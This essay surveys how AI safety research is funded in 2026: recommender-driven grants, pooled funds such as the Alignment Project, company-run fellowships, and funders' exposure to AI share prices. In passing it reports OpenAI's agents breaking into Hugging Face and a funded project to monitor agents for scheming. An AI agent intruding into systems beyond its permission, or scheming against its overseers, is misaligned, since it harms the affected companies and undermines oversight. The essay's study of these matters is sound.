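A shared list could still help funders see which topics they have all left out. If five funders each publish 20 topics, together they may cover much of the field, but none of them is responsible for checking what is missing from all five lists. Someone could check the Singapore list for topics that appear in no funder's call. That would take much less agreement than ranking the topics, and each funder could decide for itself whether to fill a gap.

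### Funds that rely on individual judgement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks individuals to recommend grants. According to Shapira, its main track had six recommenders in 2026, and two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, had three each. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* mentions further tracks on animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. Its author, Scott Alexander, was also evaluating grants that year.

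The fund's priorities are Tallinn's, and his first is to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Shapira says Tallinn divides this work into efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits on training and a global off switch, and efforts to make AI go well if it arrives anyway. These priorities are so broad that a recommender's own opinions can easily determine which applicants get money.

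Recommenders say how much they value giving each applicant more money, and a computer simulation combines their answers. The process is meant to favour applicants whom at least one recommender strongly supports over those whom everyone mildly likes. Suppose each of six recommenders independently has a 20% chance of being keen on an unusual proposal:

Chance that at least one is keen = 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

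If the proposal needed support from four of the six, its chance would be less than 2%. A single enthusiastic recommender can therefore get funding for a good idea that a committee would leave off its list, but also for a bad one. As with independent funders, this works only if the recommenders have different blind spots.

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) describes how one recommender made these choices. He spent far more than the required hours but still couldn't investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He gave low priority to training people and supporting other organisations, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour such work. He continued to support mathematical research on how an ideal AI agent would reason, another area that did poorly in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

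This is a reasonable way to divide the work if his guess about the others is right. If all the recommenders make the same guess, nobody funds training. They could avoid that by exchanging provisional choices. A public list of open problems wouldn't help, because it doesn't show what the others plan to support.

A fund like this is harder for outsiders to predict than one with an agenda. But some of its recommenders write at length in public, so applicants can find out what those recommenders care about. Applicants may find their blogs more useful than *The Singapore Consensus*.

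### How funders try to coordinate

The Alignment Project is the clearest attempt to pool money. Its 16 backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. They share one agenda and one selection process, which saves them from assessing the same proposals separately. They can still fund other research on their own, so a mistake in the agenda wouldn't affect all their funding.

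Companies have a smaller joint effort, the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. The funded projects included one to monitor agents for scheming and one to detect biological threats. The two philanthropic funders behind Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* also wrote a joint call asking how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe.

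Other projects share information and leave the choice to each donor. The platform grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round in 2026 for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. The platform keeps a public record of funding opportunities where people can post evaluations and donors can coordinate. Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, scientists divided their work much better when they could see what the others were doing. Funders might also divide their work better if they could see each other's grants.

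Funders who know what research they want may still not find people to do it. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited its spending. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, he was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar problem in 2021, when he struggled to find worthy applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By 2025 the fund had more good applications than it could support.

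The Alignment Project's 800 applications also suggest that the supply of researchers has grown, though many applications don't necessarily mean many excellent projects. The field may now be short of people who can start large organisations. Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 to invite founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

A list of problems may not be enough to guide the spending of very large sums. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, put the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at $180 billion in spring 2026 and complained that nobody seemed to have a concrete idea of how to spend hundreds of billions on making AI go well. He offered a prize for strategies and specified that naming an important cause wasn't enough. Open-problems lists usually name important problems without estimating how many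 people or how much money each could usefully absorb.

### Money that depends on AI companies

AI safety depends more on a single source of money than the number of funders suggests. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), published in November, lists questions Chen wrote for a strategy summit. The first was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter had got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher.

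That figure is a guess, but the worry is sound. Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. If both are right, a crash in AI shares could reduce several funders' budgets at once, and an applicant turned down by one would have trouble finding another with money.

Moskovitz's direct exposure to Anthropic may be fairly small. In November 2025, Forbes India put his and Tuna's stake at about $500 million, compared with roughly $21 billion in his personal fortune and their foundation. The couple had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value has roughly quadrupled since February 2026, when Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $380 billion. If the stake has also quadrupled,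 it is still only about a tenth of the $21 billion. However, Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, whose parent company is also investing heavily in AI.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI stopped advancing. This is partly right, since slower progress would leave more time to solve the problems. But a fall in share prices needn't stop the research, and the systems companies had already released would still need monitoring.

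Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as increasingly tied to the value of the companies being examined. Her example is Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. The grant had funded an organisation with the right skills before anybody knew of the incident. This is a good argument for funding some groups as a whole, rather than only projects that fit a current list.

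### Whether company money steers the agenda

Companies can influence research more directly by paying for it. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The company said the gift would not affect which projects were chosen, according to Business Today. It described the gift as increasing the number of vetted projects the fund could support.

The dates support this for the first round, since UK AISI had published its agenda in July 2025 and OpenAI was among the backers who joined after the launch. The subjects of the grants also give little sign of company control. Several are in mathematics and economics, far from the work that would improve next year's products. OpenAI said it wanted such research because outside teams can test ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, which is a plausible reason.

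A company can influence a fund it gives to without interfering in selection. A fund that hopes for another gift may avoid subjects that would embarrass the donor, and researchers may avoid proposing them. Anthropic had backed the Alignment Project from the start, and the project's agenda referred applicants to Anthropic's own list for ideas. That could help applicants propose useful work, but it also brings a company's view of which problems are important into a public programme.

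The risk is greater when a company writes the list and runs the programme itself. Thinking Machines Lab funds researchers with credits for Tinker, its product for adapting AI models. Its suggested topics mostly concern open-weight models, which the company also releases, and many of the experiments involve training a model further to see what changes. These are worthwhile questions, and the company invites other ideas. But the credits are most useful to researchers whose question needs Tinker, and they don't cover salaries.

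OpenAI's fellowship for outside researchers has seven priority areas, including robustness, privacy and the oversight of agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Fellows get a stipend, mentors and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. They would find it difficult to study how OpenAI uses its most advanced models internally or why companies fail to apply known safeguards, although the 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* calls for research on both.

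Comparing topics across funders would be a simple check for company influence. If programmes with company money regularly left out questions about companies' own conduct, while independent programmes included them, that would be a reason for concern. It wouldn't prove that donors had interfered, because a company may fund the technical work it understands best.

### If AI systems do the research

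AI systems increasingly carry out research, which could change what a priority list is for. According to a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a November 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor twice as fast as a year earlier. If safety research sped up as much, funders could fund work on more of the problems on their lists.

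Here is an invented example. A project costs $400,000 in researchers' time and $100,000 in computing, so $10 million pays for 20 projects. AI agents then do 90% of the researchers' work at negligible extra cost, but people have to spend another $60,000 checking the results. The cost per project falls to $200,000:

$40,000 + $100,000 + $60,000 = $200,000

The same budget now pays for 50 projects, still fewer than half the 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Computing and checking make up 80% of the cost, so the funder would have to decide which projects get the scarce computers and expert reviewers. A ranking would still be useful, but it would need to account for how easily people can check each project's results.

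Automation might also make it easier to move research into neglected subjects. Unlike the scientists Myers studied, an AI agent has no career to protect and doesn't need a bigger grant to change subjects. This would help most with well-defined experiments that have a clear measure of success. A vague question could lead to many automated studies that technically match it without helping to answer it.

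Safety research may not speed up as much as other AI research. In *AI #194* (November 2026), Zvi reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperformed on safety research tasks. One model's results can't show how automated safety research will develop. But if AI agents are better at making models more capable than at making them safe, new problems will appear faster than funders can get the old ones solved, and a list that takes a year to write will be even less useful.

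### What the grant records could show

No well-known study has sorted AI safety grants under the headings of a community-wide list or tested whether such a list changed what funders paid for, though a lesser-known one may exist. Such a study could start with Manifund's database and UK AISI's list of awardees. Broad headings would cause the same trouble as they did in the children's cancer mapping. A $36 million grant to an organisation like Redwood can also cover many subjects, and grant records don't include the safety research that companies do in-house.

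Some funding that might seem to follow from the lists came before them. Open Philanthropy issued its call in February 2025, three months before the Singapore list and O'Brien and colleagues' survey came out, so neither can have prompted it. The Alignment Project's agenda appeared in July, after both, but it drew on work that UK AISI and its collaborators were already doing, so a shared topic wouldn't show that UK AISI had taken it from either list.

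UK AISI could run a better test of its own call. The additional £12 million allowed it to fund more of the 101 shortlisted proposals than its first budget would have. If reviewers' scores ranked the proposals, researchers could compare applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff to see whether those who were funded did more alignment research over the next few years. This would measure the effect of the money, but to measure the effect of the agenda, UK AISI would also have to ask applicants what they had planned to study before they read it.
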